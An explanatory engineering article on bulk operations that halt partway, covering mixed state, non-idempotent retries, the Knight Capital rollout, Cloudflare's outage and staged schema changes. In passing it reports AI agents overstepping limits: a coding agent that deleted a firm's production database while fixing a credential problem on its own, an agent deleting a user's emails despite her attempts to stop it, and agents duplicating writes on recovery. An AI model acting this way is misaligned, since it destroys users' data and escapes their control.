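# Half-finished bulk operations by AI agents: mixed state, idempotency and resumption

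## What is left when a bulk operation stops partway?

A staged bulk operation applies one change to many items in successive groups, called slices, instead of all at once. The items may be database rows, files, servers or program modules. Engineers have run such operations with scripts and database tools for decades, and more recently have begun to hand them to AI agents. In an agent, a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a database query, a shell command or a payment service. The software around the model, called the harness, runs those calls and manages the model's input.

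A halt is any stop before the last slice is done, whatever the cause. It leaves a mixed state, in which some items have been changed and others have not.

Bulk work suits agents because a person can describe it in a sentence but might need days to do it by hand. According to its Shopify App Store listing, *Bulk AI* lets shop owners edit thousands of products with commands such as "Raise prices 10% on low-stock items under $20". The e-commerce platform has also been turning its own assistant from a chatbot into an agent that executes tasks, as Retail Brew reported in *Shopify plugs in more AI power to merchant assistant* (2025). Agents are also commonly used to clean up records. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes one that reads a cleaning company's job forms and decides whether each one updates an existing record or starts a new one. The same article covers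 a product from the security company Rubrik that reverses agents' changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories, which are roughly the places where this work now happens.

### Why the change is rarely one transaction

A database transaction is atomic, meaning that the database applies either all of its changes or none. A bulk change that fits inside one transaction therefore leaves no mix of changed and unchanged records if it fails, but large changes seldom fit in one.

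Part of the reason is that a transaction normally locks each row it writes until it ends, so a single update of a million prices would keep a shop's other writers waiting. Vendors also set hard limits. In Spanner, Google's distributed database, a statement that generates more than 80,000 modification units fails, according to IT Brief UK. A million prices would be more than twelve times that limit even if each price counted as one unit.

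Leaving a mixed state is documented behaviour even in tools built for bulk changes. Spanner has a separate mode for changes of this size, which Google Cloud's *Partitioned Data Manipulation Language* describes. Spanner divides the table into partitions and runs the statement on each in its own small transaction, so the change is atomic within a partition but not across the table. If someone cancels the operation, Spanner cancels the partitions then running, starts no new ones, and does not roll back those already finished. If an error stops it, the statement may have run on some partitions and never on others. Even after a success, the row count Spanner returns is only a lower bound. Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, behaves much the same way when it updates documents in batches. A failure ends the request, but the updates that had already succeeded "still stick, they are not rolled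 back", according to Elastic's *Update documents*.

Most real changes also extend beyond one database. A read-write transaction in Spanner can cover many tables but only one database (Google Cloud, *Transactions overview*), whereas a price change may have to reach the shop's catalogue, a search index and a listing on another company's marketplace. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies a customer through three independent services, and explains that no local transaction can make an uncooperative remote service atomic. Some effects are also outside any database. A rollback can't make the customer forget a notification they have already read.

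### How operations halt

The simplest cause is a crash. Many agents work by writing short blocks of code that issue several calls, and an ordinary exception on one line stops the block after the earlier lines have taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined 13,988 recorded agent runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated applications for shopping, mail, payments and the like. They found 1,897 blocks that had failed without an injected fault and had at least one write before the failing line.

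Services can also stop operations. A rate limit makes a service refuse further requests for a while, and an outage makes it refuse all of them. These causes are easier to handle than others. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) includes a catalogue of faults for testing agents, in which a request refused for either reason has certainly not run.

An agent can also stop because its money or token budget runs out, or because its context window (the stretch of text the model can take into account at once) fills up. tianpan.co's *Designing for Partial Completion*, a post on a personal engineering blog, argues that as the context fills, the agent makes poorer decisions and forgets steps well before it reaches any hard limit. If that is right, the slices processed just before a halt caused by a full context are more suspect than the early ones.

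A bulk operation can stop because credentials expire or because the agent reaches a step it never had permission to perform. Zhu and colleagues explain that some services check authority when they accept a request and others when the effect commits. In the first case, a request accepted just before expiry can still take effect afterwards. An agent may also carry on when it ought to stop. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software firm PocketOS, described a coding agent that met a mismatched credential during routine work in a test environment, tried to fix the problem itself, and deleted the firm's production database in one call. The hosting company later recovered the data.

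Finally, an alarm in the monitoring software or a person watching may stop the run. An agent built on OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, before she physically intervened, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). In a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Human stops tend to land at arbitrary points, because people who see data disappearing don't wait for the current slice to finish.

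The causes also differ in how much of the agent's record of its progress survives. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) distinguishes a brief interruption, after which the agent can resume the original call, from the loss of the process's memory. After that loss, continuing depends on state stored elsewhere.

### Changed, untouched and unknown

A bulk operation that stops partway usually leaves some items finished, some unfinished, and some whose condition the agent cannot determine from what it has received.

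Because requests cross a network, some may be in flight when the operation stops, meaning the agent has sent them but has not yet confirmed or ruled out their effect. If a request times out, or returns an error that does not reveal whether the action took effect, the outcome is ambiguous. Li distinguishes five possibilities: the service never ran the request, ran it, will run it late, ran part of it, or ran it more than once. A timeout looks the same in the first three cases, so the agent cannot tell whether the request was lost, the acknowledgement was lost, or the request is still on its way.

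An agent can sometimes query the target to find out whether a write took effect. According to Google Cloud's *Interface DatabaseClient*, after a cancelled or timed-out write to Spanner, only a further database operation can show whether the database applied the changes, though it will have applied them at most once. Checking is harder on other services. In Li's simulated mail service, modelled on common production behaviour, a search of the sent folder lags by 120 seconds, and one of the simulated social platforms offers no listing of posts. Late requests are the hardest case. The test faults include requests that take effect 90 seconds after the agent sends them, and others that take effect between 40 seconds and two hours later. A query made before the request takes effect correctly shows no change, but the item still changes later.

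Stopping the agent does not necessarily stop the operation. Unless the service offers a way to cancel, it will finish processing any request it has already accepted, so an item that was untouched when the agent stopped may be changed a few minutes later.

### A price rise that stops in slice 38

Suppose an agent has to raise 1,000,000 product prices by 10%. It works in 100 slices of 10,000 and stops 6,200 items into slice 38. The 37 complete slices cover 370,000 prices, so 376,200 prices now have the increase and 623,800 do not.

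Those figures are what an observer with full sight of the catalogue would count. The agent may have less. If it sends prices in requests of 200, slice 38 has had 31 requests, and if the last of these timed out, the agent can confirm 376,000 changes and has 200 items in the unknown group. For the moment, though, take the count as exact. Even then, the three obvious ways to continue all go wrong:

| Response to the halt | Prices up 10% | Prices up 21% | Prices unchanged |
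|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restart from the first item | 623,800 | 376,200 | 0 |
| Restart slice 38 | 993,800 | 6,200 | 0 |
| Skip to slice 39 | 996,200 | 0 | 3,800 |

The 21% comes from applying the rise twice, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. A $20 item goes to $22 and then to $24.20, which doesn't look like a mistake. Restarting from the beginning at least produces an error big enough for somebody to notice. The smaller errors may last longer, because a spot check of 100 random prices would miss all 6,200 double increases about 54% of the time and all 3,800 omissions about 68% of the time.

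Agents do make the kind of restart shown in the table. Trofimov and Novikov report that in 70.6% of the 1,897 failed blocks in AppWorld, the agent rewrote its code and issued the earlier writes again. Repeating writes is sometimes harmless, but from a closer study of 200 episodes they estimate that 24.6% of confirmed partial executions led to a harmful recovery. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample duplicated an effect. Half of the 200 episodes come from models released before 2025, and one small open model accounts for 86 of the other 100, so these figures are weak evidence about today's best agents.

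The trouble comes from the form of the instruction. An action is idempotent if it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. "Set this price to $22" is idempotent, but "raise this price by 10%" is not. Google Cloud's documentation gives a similar example, in which setting a marketing budget to 1,000 is safe but multiplying it by 1.5 is not. That warning is about network retries, which can cause Spanner to run a statement more than once on some partitions. A relative price rise run this way could be applied twice to some prices even if nobody interrupted it.

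The other remedy is a better record. A checkpoint is a durable record of progress from which work can continue, for example "slice 37 complete". That checkpoint alone leads to the case in the second row of the table, because it doesn't record what happened to the 6,200 items after it. A ledger is more detailed. It is a durable list, kept outside the agent's memory, of what the agent attempted on each item and the result. Without one, people have to reconstruct events from whatever traces remain. The developer Sebastien Guillemot stopped an agent's deletion of his home directory too late, but recovered most of his data from git, nix, session logs and similar traces, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

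With or without a good record, someone has to decide whether to roll forward, by finishing the remaining items, or roll back, by returning the changed items to their earlier state. Both require knowing which items were changed, even though rolling back sounds more cautious. Dividing every price in the catalogue by 1.1 would restore the 376,200 changed prices but also cut the other 623,800 by about 9%.

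Some effects can't be erased, only offset by a later action, which is called compensation. If customers have bought at the higher price, for example, the shop can refund the difference. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes internal state, which a system can reconstruct, from external effects, which require compensation. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo.

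### What to settle before the next step

Whoever or whatever takes over after a halt faces three questions. The first is what has changed, and the answer has to cover all three groups, including requests that may still take effect.

The system can probably run for a few hours with the price rise only partly applied, though it will be awkward if two sizes of the same shirt differ by 10%. In other cases the mixed state is itself dangerous, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012 when new software had reached only some of its servers. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which rests on a since-deleted Reddit post, describes a smaller case. An agent's file clean-up destroyed the stored contents of a code repository but left its index intact, so the version-control system could still list thousands of files that it could no longer restore.

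*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats a retry as safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not run, the action is idempotent, or something removes duplicates. Resending the 10% rise to the 200 items whose request timed out meets none of these conditions. Until the agent can establish what happened to those items, it has good reason to leave them alone and work on the 623,800 that it knows it never sent.

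## Why can a half-updated fleet do more harm than the old or the new version alone?

A half-finished price rise leaves every product with a price that works on its own, but servers depend more on one another. A fleet is a group of servers that do the same job, which exchange messages with other software and read records that other software wrote. If an operation halts after updating only some of the servers, the rest may receive messages whose meaning has changed since their code was written. The combination can fail even if each version works alone. At Knight Capital, a failure of this kind lasted about 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million.

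### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight was a US broker-dealer, a firm that trades shares for its customers and for itself, and it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, investigated the failure, and the facts below come from the order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

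Knight's order router, SMARS, took each "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part.

The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. To switch on the new code, Knight reused the flag (a yes/no setting sent with an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. That would have been safe if Knight had removed Power Peg from every server that would receive the flag.

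Power Peg had also become dangerous. While Knight still used it, the code counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if activated, Power Peg would keep sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

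Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure requiring it, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg and lacked the new code. The rollout was in effect a bulk operation that had stopped one item short, while everyone involved believed it was complete.

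From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff, naming the router and giving the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. Nobody acted on the warning before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then processed the new programme's orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders rapidly and without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

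For 212 parent orders from customers, the router sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. These produced over 4 million executions (completed trades), or nearly 19,000 per parent order, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The SEC (2013) described the 4 million as orders in its press release but as executions in its formal order against Knight. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a short position (shares sold without owning them) of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

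### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. According to the SEC, this made the problem worse, because incoming orders now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

An illustration with evenly spread load shows how much worse it could get. Suppose each of the eight servers receives an equal share of the orders that carry the flag:

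| Code on the eight servers | Meaning of the flag on incoming orders | Flagged orders that start Power Peg |
|---|---|---:|
| Old on all eight, before the rollout | Not in use | None |
| New on all eight, as planned | New programme | None |
| New on seven, old on one | New programme | 1 in 8 |
| Old on all eight, after the removal | New programme | All |

Removing the new code made the eight servers match one another, but none of them matched the incoming orders. From 1 August the orders carried a flag that meant "use the new programme", and they kept carrying it after the removal. The removal would have been a sensible repair if only the servers had changed.

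So the number of updated servers is a poor measure of how far such a change has progressed, because it leaves out who is already sending messages in the new form. Copying the new code to the eighth server, or refusing orders that carried the flag, would have kept further orders away from Power Peg. Disconnecting the router from the market would have done more, because it would also have stopped child orders from reaching the market for parent orders already in the loop. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

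It's unclear how much the removal added to the loss. The SEC doesn't give the time of the removal or the number of orders for each server. It also says the 212 orders arrived before the market opened, so it's hard to tell whether they include the ones that later activated Power Peg on the other seven servers. The eightfold increase in the table therefore illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate of what happened.

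### Can a regulator's order explain the accident?

John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, thought his colleagues were reading too much into the SEC's findings. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a Kitchen Soap blog post from the same month as the SEC's order, he argued that the order should not serve as a post-mortem, which engineers write to explain a failure and prevent another. A regulator's job is to compare what a firm did with what the rules require. The result is a list of counterfactuals, statements about what people could have done differently. For example, the SEC wrote that a simple double-check could have found the missed server. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the new code.

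The attempted repair is a good test of Allspaw's argument. He asked whether it would surprise anyone that a team which had just deployed new code, and then found a problem, went back to the last version that worked, even if the decision looks reckless in hindsight. He also asked questions that can't be answered from the order: what signals had made removing the new code look like a repair, and whether the staff who received the warning emails had seen such messages before and had any reason to trust them.

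A reader commenting as JC under the Kitchen Soap post replied that the SEC had been right about what mattered most. Since 2010 its rules had required automatic risk limits at the point where orders leave for the market, and such limits contain the damage whatever has gone wrong upstream. This seems to me the stronger kind of counterfactual, because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a problem. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any control that could stop the trading.

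Readers of the SEC order also disagree about which mistake was the worst. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, J. R. Varma wrote that the biggest failure was the untested code move of 2005 and that the missing second check was perhaps the least serious. He did not list the reused flag as a failure, although the eighth server would probably have ignored or rejected the new orders if they had used a new flag. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The order is better evidence of the sequence of technical events than of why people acted as they did, but only the technical events are needed to explain how the half-updated fleet caused harm.

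### One value, two meanings

Engineers call it version skew when parts of a system that communicate with each other run different versions. Skew is easiest to notice when an old server receives something it cannot read and reports an error, and harder to notice when both versions accept the same message, flag or record but interpret it differently, as happened at Knight.

Stored data can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent converts a shop's catalogue from prices in dollars to prices in cents and halts partway. A stored price of 2200 means $22 if the agent has reached that product and $2,200 if it hasn't. The two cases look identical in the data, and the checkout software will charge the wrong amount for some products whichever version the shop runs.

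*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines 123 upgrade failures from the issue trackers of eight open-source systems. Of these, 82 came from the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. The study includes only failures that cannot occur without an upgrade, which excludes ordinary bugs in the new version.

The study attributed 63% of the failures to incompatible interaction between two versions, and another 33% to conflicts between the upgrade procedure and the system's normal work. In one such conflict, a program writing to HDFS waited 30 seconds for a storage server to restart, which was long enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade. The program then marked the server as permanently bad, and new data had too few copies. Configuration and software libraries caused the few remaining failures.

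Of the failures from version interaction, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved network messages. Failures through messages, about 31 of the 123 cases by these percentages, can happen only when both versions are running at once. Stored data can cause trouble even if the operator shuts down the whole fleet and updates every server before restarting, because the new software still has to read what the old software wrote. Updating everything at once therefore removes only part of the risk.

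About a third of the incompatibilities concerned the meaning of data, and the rest concerned its format. In one case in Kafka, a system for passing streams of messages between programs, an older client sent a request with its retention time set to a default value. The newer server could read the request, but it treated the default as a case where no expiry time was needed and left that field empty. Other code then tried to use the empty field, and the system failed.

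A seemingly harmless addition can also change the meaning of existing values. HDFS developers identified storage types by their position in a list, then inserted a new type in the middle. The number for every later type increased by one, so an old server and a new one could interpret the same number sent between them as different types.

The usual defence is to attach a version number to everything a program stores or sends, and to check it on arrival. Zhang and colleagues found that developers often got this wrong too. Cassandra servers send each other short status messages, but they used to exchange version numbers over a separate connection. If the status message arrived first, an old server treated a newly updated one as old and started an operation that Cassandra forbids during upgrades. The developers fixed this by putting the version number in the status message.

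Upgrade failures also tended to be severe: about 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general. Roughly one in seven upgrade failures degraded the service only during a rolling upgrade, in which servers take turns to restart with the new version, and the service could recover once the upgrade finished. A halt is particularly bad for this group because the problem then lasts until somebody intervenes.

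These findings don't show how often upgrades fail. The researchers searched for reports containing the word "upgrade", and operators who recovered by returning to the old version may never have filed one. In an earlier random sample of 198 failures in distributed systems, only seven were upgrade failures. No failure in the upgrade study needed more than three servers to reproduce, and close to 90% needed no special timing, so a team can look for most of these faults on a very small test system, provided that it runs the two versions together or one after the other.

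*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically generates tests for upgrades, and reports 15 previously unknown data-format faults in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase. Developers have confirmed eight of them. Six of the 15 crash the whole cluster, and four lose or corrupt data.

### How often a request meets both versions

Even a small rollout can expose many requests to version skew, because one request often touches several servers. Let *f* be the fraction of servers with the new version, and suppose that a request touches *k* servers, each picked at random and independently of the others. The chance that all of them are new is f^k, and the chance that all of them are old is (1 − f)^k. In every other case the request meets both versions, so:

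P(both versions) = 1 − f^k − (1 − f)^k

For three servers, this is 1 − 0.001 − 0.729 = 0.27 with a tenth of the fleet updated and 1 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.75 with half updated.

| Servers touched by a request | 1% updated | 10% updated | 50% updated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2% | 18% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 75% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.8% |

The formula is symmetric, so a fleet that is 90% updated mixes versions as often as one that is 10% updated, and the halfway point is the worst place to halt. If a rollout proceeds at a steady pace, the chance of mixing versions averages (k − 1)/(k + 1) from start to finish. For three servers, that average is one half, but a halt at the halfway point keeps the chance at three quarters for as long as the halt lasts.

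The same arithmetic applies to records. When the price rise stopped in slice 38, about 37.6% of the products had the new price, so a random basket of three products would contain both old and new prices about 70% of the time.

The formula assumes that a request's servers are chosen independently, which may not hold. Many sites keep each user's requests on one group of servers, and if the rollout updates a whole group at a time, few requests will meet both versions. In a small fleet, the formula can instead give too low a figure. If four of eight servers are updated, a request that must use three different servers meets both versions 86% of the time, not 75%. Meeting both versions is harmless unless they disagree about something the request uses, so the failure rate may be far lower than the share of requests that meet both.

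Knight's failure doesn't fit the formula. If each order goes to a single server, *k* is 1 and the chance of meeting two versions is zero. The conflict was between the server and the order, so the exposed share was the fraction of servers still running the old code, 1 − f. That share falls to zero as the rollout finishes and rises to 100% if somebody reverses it. Either finishing or reversing a rollout removes a conflict that is only between servers, but reversing it worsens a conflict between the old code and messages or records already in the new form.

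### Cloudflare's good and bad files

A partial update can also make the cause of a failure harder to find. Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, many of whom began to see error pages on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a permissions change in a database cluster.

Cloudflare detects bots with a machine-learning model that judges requests by a set of traits, or "features", listed in a file. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network. Engineers were gradually changing the permissions on the cluster that ran the query. On the updated part of the cluster, the query had access to a second set of tables and returned duplicate rows, because it did not specify which database to search. The resulting file exceeded a limit of 200 features, and the software that routes traffic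 failed when it loaded the file.

On the part of the cluster without the change, the same query still produced a good file. The network received either a good file or a bad one every five minutes, so it kept recovering and failing again. We can use the mixing formula to estimate roughly how often it changed state by treating two successive runs as two servers. If half of the cluster was updated and each run landed on a random part of it, each file would differ from the previous one half of the time, and the network would change state about every ten minutes.

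Internal errors don't usually come and go like this, so the team at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted outside its own network, coincidentally went down too, making an attack look more likely. The failure became constant once every part of the cluster had the change. At 14:24 UTC engineers stopped new files from being generated. By 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, they had restored an earlier file and most traffic was flowing again.

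For visitors, then, the fully updated cluster was worse than the half-updated one, because every file it produced was bad. The harm specific to the mixed state was that engineers spent time on a false explanation. A record of which part of the cluster produced each file would have revealed the pattern, but only if somebody had thought to check it.

Ordinary health checks may not help either. Microsoft says its outage on 29 October 2025 began with configuration changes made across two versions of its control plane, the software that manages its network settings. Together, these changes produced incompatible metadata. The failure was delayed, appearing only after the changes had passed every health check.

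## How can a database change be staged so that every stopping point works?

Knight's failure happened because old code received a new flag and gave it another meaning. Any change to a database's schema (the definition of its tables and columns) can cause the same problem, because the servers that use the database can't all switch to new code at once. Engineers therefore usually change the schema in steps, chosen so that each version of the software can share the data with the next. The change can then stop between any two steps, for any length of time, and the system will keep working.

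Engineers call this method expand and contract, or parallel change. They add the new form beside the old one, move data and readers across, and remove the old form last. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky, who explained it in a 2010 talk.

### Splitting a name column in six steps

Suppose a shop stores each customer's name in one column, `full_name`, and wants `first_name` and `last_name` instead. Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?* warns that a one-step change, such as renaming a column, works only if there is no live traffic. If the shop replaced `full_name` in one step while updating its servers in turn, those still running the old code would query a column that no longer exists.

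Expand and contract needs six steps and three new versions of the application. If the original is version A, the steps are:

1. Add the two new columns. They must accept empty values, because version A will not fill them in when it adds a customer.
2. Install version B, which writes the name in both forms but still reads `full_name`. Hodgson (2023) gives the usual term for this, a dual write.
3. Backfill, which means filling in the new columns for customers who were there before version B.
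4. Install version C, which reads the new columns and still writes both forms.
5. Install version D, which reads and writes only the new columns.
6. Drop `full_name`.

*Using the expand and contract pattern for schema changes*, a guide from the database software company Prisma, adds a test after the backfill. The team queries the new columns while customers still see names from the old column, so a mistake in the backfill doesn't affect them yet.

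| Step | Versions that can run | What a halt leaves | Can the shop go back to version A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add columns | A | Two empty columns | Yes |
| 2. Write both forms | A and B | Both forms for some customers, only `full_name` for the rest | Yes |
| 3. Backfill | B | The same, with more customers in both forms | Yes, but a later attempt must repeat the backfill |
| 4. Switch reads | B and C | Some servers reading each form, with both forms up to date | Yes, losing any detail that only the new columns can hold |
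| 5. Stop writing the old form | C and D | `full_name` missing or out of date for some customers | Only after rebuilding `full_name`, with some loss |
| 6. Drop the old column | D | Only the new columns | Only with a backup |

Only versions next to each other in the sequence can run together. If A and C ran at the same time, A would save a changed name only in `full_name`, and C would keep showing the old name from the new columns. The team has to confirm that every server has finished one step before starting the next, because a single missed server, like Knight's eighth, is enough to break the scheme.

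Rolling back gets riskier in stages. Until the backfill ends, `full_name` is complete and current, so the shop only has to reinstall the older code. According to Prisma's guide, a rollback can first lose data once reads switch to the new columns, because the old structure can't store anything unique to the new design. The guide mentions a customer called Juan Carlos Ferdinand Garcia, whose name a script may well split in the wrong place. If he corrects the split, `full_name` still holds the same four words, so the correction exists only in the new columns and a rollback would lose it.

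Once version D is running, the old column stops changing. New customers have no `full_name` (so the team must first remove any rule that makes the column compulsory), and customers who change their names have an outdated one. The shop can rebuild the column by joining the two new ones, but this puts names in the wrong order for customers who write their family name first, and it omits anything the new columns didn't store, such as a title. Dropping the old column deletes the original text for every customer. A backup would restore it, but without any changes made since the backup.

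The loss begins when version D is installed, one step before the column is dropped, because from then on the old column grows more out of date. A team that wants time to change its mind should therefore wait while version C is running and both forms are current.

### Two ways to get the backfill wrong

Stopping during the backfill is harmless in itself, because nothing reads the new columns yet, and the work can resume if there is a record of how far it got. The two serious mistakes both involve timing and leave wrong names in rows that look finished.

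One mistake is to start the backfill before every server writes both forms. Say the backfill reaches Ana Silva at 10:00 and fills in "Ana" and "Silva". At 10:05 she changes her name to Ana Costa through a server that still runs version A, which updates only `full_name`. The backfill has already passed her row and won't return to it. Nobody notices until version C starts reading the new columns and shows her name as Ana Silva again.

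New customers added by such a server are easier to find because their new columns are empty. A query for empty columns would miss Ana, so the team would have to compare the two forms for every customer.

Going back to version A during the backfill and then trying again causes the same fault, so the backfill must be repeated, as shown in the table. Prisma's guide also allows a team to migrate the data before changing the application. That order is safe only if a later step catches the changes that the backfill missed, such as a second pass over all the rows once version B is on every server.

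The other mistake can happen even if every server writes both forms. The backfill reads "Ana Silva". A second later Ana changes her surname, and version B updates all three columns. The backfill then writes "Ana" and "Silva" from its earlier read, overwriting the new surname.

A conditional write prevents this. The database fills in the new columns only if `full_name` is still "Ana Silva"; otherwise, the backfill reads the row again. An ordinary script may leave only milliseconds between reading and writing, but an AI agent that asks a language model how to divide each unusual name will leave seconds. If it collects a few thousand names before writing any, the gap could be minutes, and with a large customer base somebody will probably edit a name in that time.

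### Adding an index in F1

Google had a harder version of the problem in F1, the database behind its advertising business, because it had no reliable list of running servers. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that works without such a list and proves that the method doesn't corrupt data.

Each F1 server kept a copy of the schema in memory and used it to translate requests into reads and writes on a shared store. The hundreds of servers loaded a new schema at different times. Rae and colleagues use the example of adding an index, a separate list that lets a database find rows by some value without reading the whole table.

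Suppose the shop adds an index on `last_name`. Server 2 has loaded the new schema and Server 1 has not. Server 2 adds Ana Costa, writing both her row and an index entry. Server 1 then deletes her row, but its schema doesn't include the index, so it leaves the entry in place. A search that uses only the index will still return a customer whose row is gone. Rae and colleagues call this leftover entry orphan data.

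The reverse order causes a different error. Server 1 adds Ben Costa without writing an index entry, so Server 2 doesn't find him when it uses the index to look for customers called Costa. The paper's term for such a missing entry is "integrity anomaly". Both errors remain after every server has the new schema.

F1 avoids them by putting two states between "absent", in which servers don't know of the index, and "public", in which they use it for everything:

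- In the delete-only state, a server removes index entries when it deletes or changes a row, but creates none and does not search the index.
- In the write-only state, a server creates and removes entries as it should, but still does not search the index.

The full sequence is absent, delete-only, write-only, backfill, public. In a Chinese-language blog post that shares the paper's title, *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1*, 王 (2021) works through what two servers do to the same row in five combinations of states. The table below applies the idea to Ana and Ben and adds the direct jump from absent to public. Where the table shows the public state, the backfill has already finished.

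| Newer server | Older server | Newer adds Ana, older deletes her | Older adds Ben, newer looks for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-only | Absent | No entry was made | Found without the index |
| Write-only | Delete-only | Older server removes row and entry | Found without the index |
| Public | Write-only | Older server removes row and entry | Found through the index |
| Write-only | Absent | **Orphaned entry** | Found without the index |
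| Public | Delete-only | Older server removes row and entry | **Not found** |
| Public | Absent | **Orphaned entry** | **Not found** |

In the top three rows, the servers are one state apart and nothing goes wrong. The bottom three show what happens when a state is skipped. To avoid the two errors, every server must be able to delete entries before any server creates them, and every server must create them before any server relies on them.

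F1 also waits until all the servers are in the write-only state before it backfills the index, as Justin Jaffray explains in his newsletter NULL BITMAP. If the backfill started earlier, a delete-only server could add Ben to a part of the table that the backfill had already passed, which is the same mistake that gave Ana her old surname back.

The shop's name change did not need a delete-only state because an ordinary database removes all of a row's columns when it deletes the row. F1 stored each column as a separate item, so even adding a column could leave orphans. If the shop moved customers' names to a separate table, it would have the same problem, because version A would delete a customer and leave the name behind.

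The 2015 design document for schema changes in CockroachDB, another distributed database, uses the same states and forbids jumping directly from delete-only to public. Rae and colleagues allow that jump for an optional column, where a missing value doesn't break any rule.

The proof depends on a condition that Rae and colleagues call consistency preserving. A change from an old schema to a new one preserves consistency if, starting from a database consistent with both, every operation under the old schema leaves the data consistent with the new one, and every operation under the new schema leaves it consistent with the old one. The second requirement matters even though the old schema is about to disappear, because an old server that encounters data it has no rules for can do lasting damage, as Server 1 did when it deleted Ana.

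The condition is the same in both directions, so any step that is safe forwards is also safe backwards. Engineers can remove an index by going through the states in reverse, as long as they delete its entries while every server is in the delete-only state, before the last step.

### Keeping servers one version apart

All of this fails if one server stays two versions behind. F1 prevents that with a lease, which is permission to use a schema for a limited time, typically several minutes. Each server renews its lease by reading the current schema from the shared store, and a server that can't renew shuts itself down. Google publishes at most one new schema per lease period, so a server with a valid lease is never more than one version behind.

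A slow write that a server sent under an old schema could still take effect two schema changes later. F1 therefore gives each write a deadline, after which the store rejects it. This blocks the late requests that make an ordinary halt so hard to assess, but it requires a store that supports deadlines.

If the operation stops just after publishing a schema, leases also ensure that the mixture of versions disappears within minutes, whether or not anyone resumes the operation. The servers still move to the new schema by themselves, and after one lease period any server that has not done so can no longer commit changes. At Knight, by contrast, the eighth server kept its old code until somebody looked at it. A similar lease on the router's code would have taken that server out of service before the market opened, but only if the servers could have looked up which version they were meant to run.

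The backfill can take much longer than a lease. Rae and colleagues thought a single transaction would be impractical, so they designed the backfill to be resumable and idempotent. It divides the table among many workers, and each worker skips any row that a user has changed since the backfill began. Skipping these rows is correct because every server is already in the write-only state, so the user's write has updated the index.

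Writing the formal model also helped Rae and colleagues find two subtle bugs in the system Google was already running.

### What current tools can pause and reverse

To change one large table, most teams use an online schema-change tool rather than build such a protocol themselves. The tool copies the data while the application keeps running.

GitHub's *gh-ost*, a tool for MySQL databases, creates an empty "ghost" table with the new schema and copies the rows into it a little at a time. To keep the copy current, it reads the binary log, in which MySQL records each change to the data. At the end it swaps the two tables. Until then the application uses only the original, so a halt does no harm beyond leaving an unfinished copy. An operator can pause the tool, which stops all its writes, and can postpone the swap until someone is available to watch it.

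Resuming after a crash is less certain. According to gh-ost's *Resuming Migrations*, the tool can resume only if the operator turned on checkpoints at the start, it saved at least one, the table holding that checkpoint still exists, and the server still has the binary logs written since. Servers usually delete old logs after some time, so an operation that stays halted for too long will have to start again. GitHub's *Releases* for gh-ost also include a fix for data loss on resuming. According to Percona's *resume your failed pt online schema change job*, another MySQL tool, pt-online-schema-change, can also resume, but only if the operator set it to save its progress before it started.

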